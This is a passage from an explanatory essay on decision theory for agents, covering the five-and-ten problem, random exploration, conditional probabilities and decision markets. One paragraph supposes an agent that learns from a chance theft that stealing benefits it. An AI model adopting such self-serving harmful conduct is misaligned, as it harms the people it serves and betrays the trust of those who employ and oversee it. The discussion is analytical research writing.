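If she can tell that she is healthy, she should condition on that too, and the value of skipping returns to 3. This is the tickle defence again, and it works when the agent can observe whatever causes the rare act. It fails if the illness won't show until morning and affects her tonight only by making her less inclined to work. A causal theorist would instead use the overall probability of illness, which is 0.009 if she always skips when ill. Skipping is then worth about 2.94.

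Soares and Fallenstein describe a more extreme case, in which an agent will almost certainly perform the worse of two acts and would perform the better one only if cosmic rays had damaged its circuits. When the agent supposes that it performs the better act, it expects to be damaged and to pay a good deal to have someone reset it, so the better act looks worse. They conclude that the main problem, more than the undefined ratio, is that conditioning reflects whatever might lead the agent to perform an act, which may have nothing to do with what the act would achieve.

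Such an error can last indefinitely, because the student who thinks skipping is worth −3.3 never skips when healthy. *Coherent Care* attributes this kind of trap, which Meulemans and colleagues also found, to unlucky initial beliefs about acts the agent rarely performs.

### Trying acts at random

If the agent occasionally picks an act at random, every act has a positive probability and leaves some evidence. In the five-and-ten problem, a program that occasionally takes the $10 at random will see that it gets $10. *Coherent Care* calls this remedy promising, especially if one takes the limit of the values as the probability of a random choice shrinks to zero.

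That limit gives the right values only when nothing else causes the act. Suppose a random device also makes the student skip on one evening in 100. Illness then accounts for 0.009 of the 0.02 probability that she skips, or 45% of the cases, and the desirability of skipping rises only to −0.15. It exceeds 2 only if the device makes her skip on more than five evenings in 100. As the device makes her skip less often, the desirability falls back towards −3.3.

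She could keep a separate record of the evenings when the device determined what she did, and use it to learn what skipping is like. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that the agent mustn't be able to tell in advance when it is going to choose at random. Otherwise it can treat random choices as a special case and apply nothing it learns from them to its other choices. They suggest that an agent that is too sure it will perform one act should perform a different one.

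Even good evidence about random acts can mislead. In one example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. A theft that occurs once, by chance, may have no bad consequences for the agent, because nobody could have predicted it and there is little point in punishing a one-off. The agent learns that stealing benefits it. But if it made stealing its policy, the interviewer would see this in the code and wouldn't hire it. There are also acts, such as driving off a bridge, that no agent should try even once.

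### Probabilities that are not ratios

Hájek and others would take conditional probabilities as basic. The agent can then be certain that she will take the $5 and still give probability 1 to getting $10 if she takes the $10. Fishburn's model has the same advantage, since it never divides by the probability of an act.

Both remedies allow the right answer but don't favour it. An agent can just as consistently give probability 1 to getting nothing, conditional on her taking the $10. She will then take the $5 every time, and nothing she sees will conflict with her opinion. *Coherent Care* suggests that conditional probabilities should match the facts even if we don't require this of the probabilities of acts, but an act that nobody ever performs has no frequencies to match.

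People usually fill this gap with general knowledge. The student knows what a $10 bill is worth because she has seen others spend them, and its value doesn't depend on who picks it up. This works as long as she can treat her act as separate from the reasons she might have for it, which ordinary conditioning did not allow.

Schwarz's tags help with part of this. If illness makes the student skip by keeping her in bed with a fever, she skips without choosing the tag for skipping, so conditioning on the tag no longer raises the probability that she is ill. If illness instead makes her *decide* to skip, the tag is evidence of illness, and the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory arises again. The advice also depends on her having chosen the tag often enough to know what follows.

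### Paying only for predictions that get tested

*FixDT* compares the false hypothesis about the motor to a weakness of futarchy, a proposal to let betting markets choose policies. People bet on how well each policy would turn out, the government adopts the one with the best forecast, and everyone who bet on the others gets their money back. Someone who wants to stop a policy can therefore bet a large sum that it would turn out very badly. If the bet stops the policy, nobody tests the prediction and the bettor loses no money.

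Demski thinks the best remedy may be Caspar Oesterheld's decision markets, in which advisers earn credit only for acts they recommend. Each adviser names an act and bids the amount it expects the act to earn. The agent follows the highest bidder, who pays the bid and receives whatever the act earns. In the five-and-ten problem, an adviser who recommends the $10 can bid up to 10 without losing money, while one who recommends the $5 can bid only 5. An adviser who believes the $10 is worthless can express this only by recommending something else, and will lose the auction, so the agent takes the $10.

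The same arrangement would help the student. An adviser who recommends skipping on evenings when she feels well could bid up to about 2.9, and so outbid an adviser who recommends studying and bids 2. The first adviser's record would depend on the evenings when she followed the advice, not on those when she was already in bed.

Errors now tend to be optimistic. An adviser who promises a payoff of 50 for burning both bills will win a round, and the agent will lose $10 finding out that the promise was false. If advisers have limited credit, each can mislead the agent only a few times, but the agent needs many similar decisions to recover the cost and must be able to survive the tests. Demski has no specific proposal for combining decision markets with fixed-point decision theory. The combination is awkward because an adviser has to name an act, and fixed-point decision theory was meant to work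 without a list of acts.
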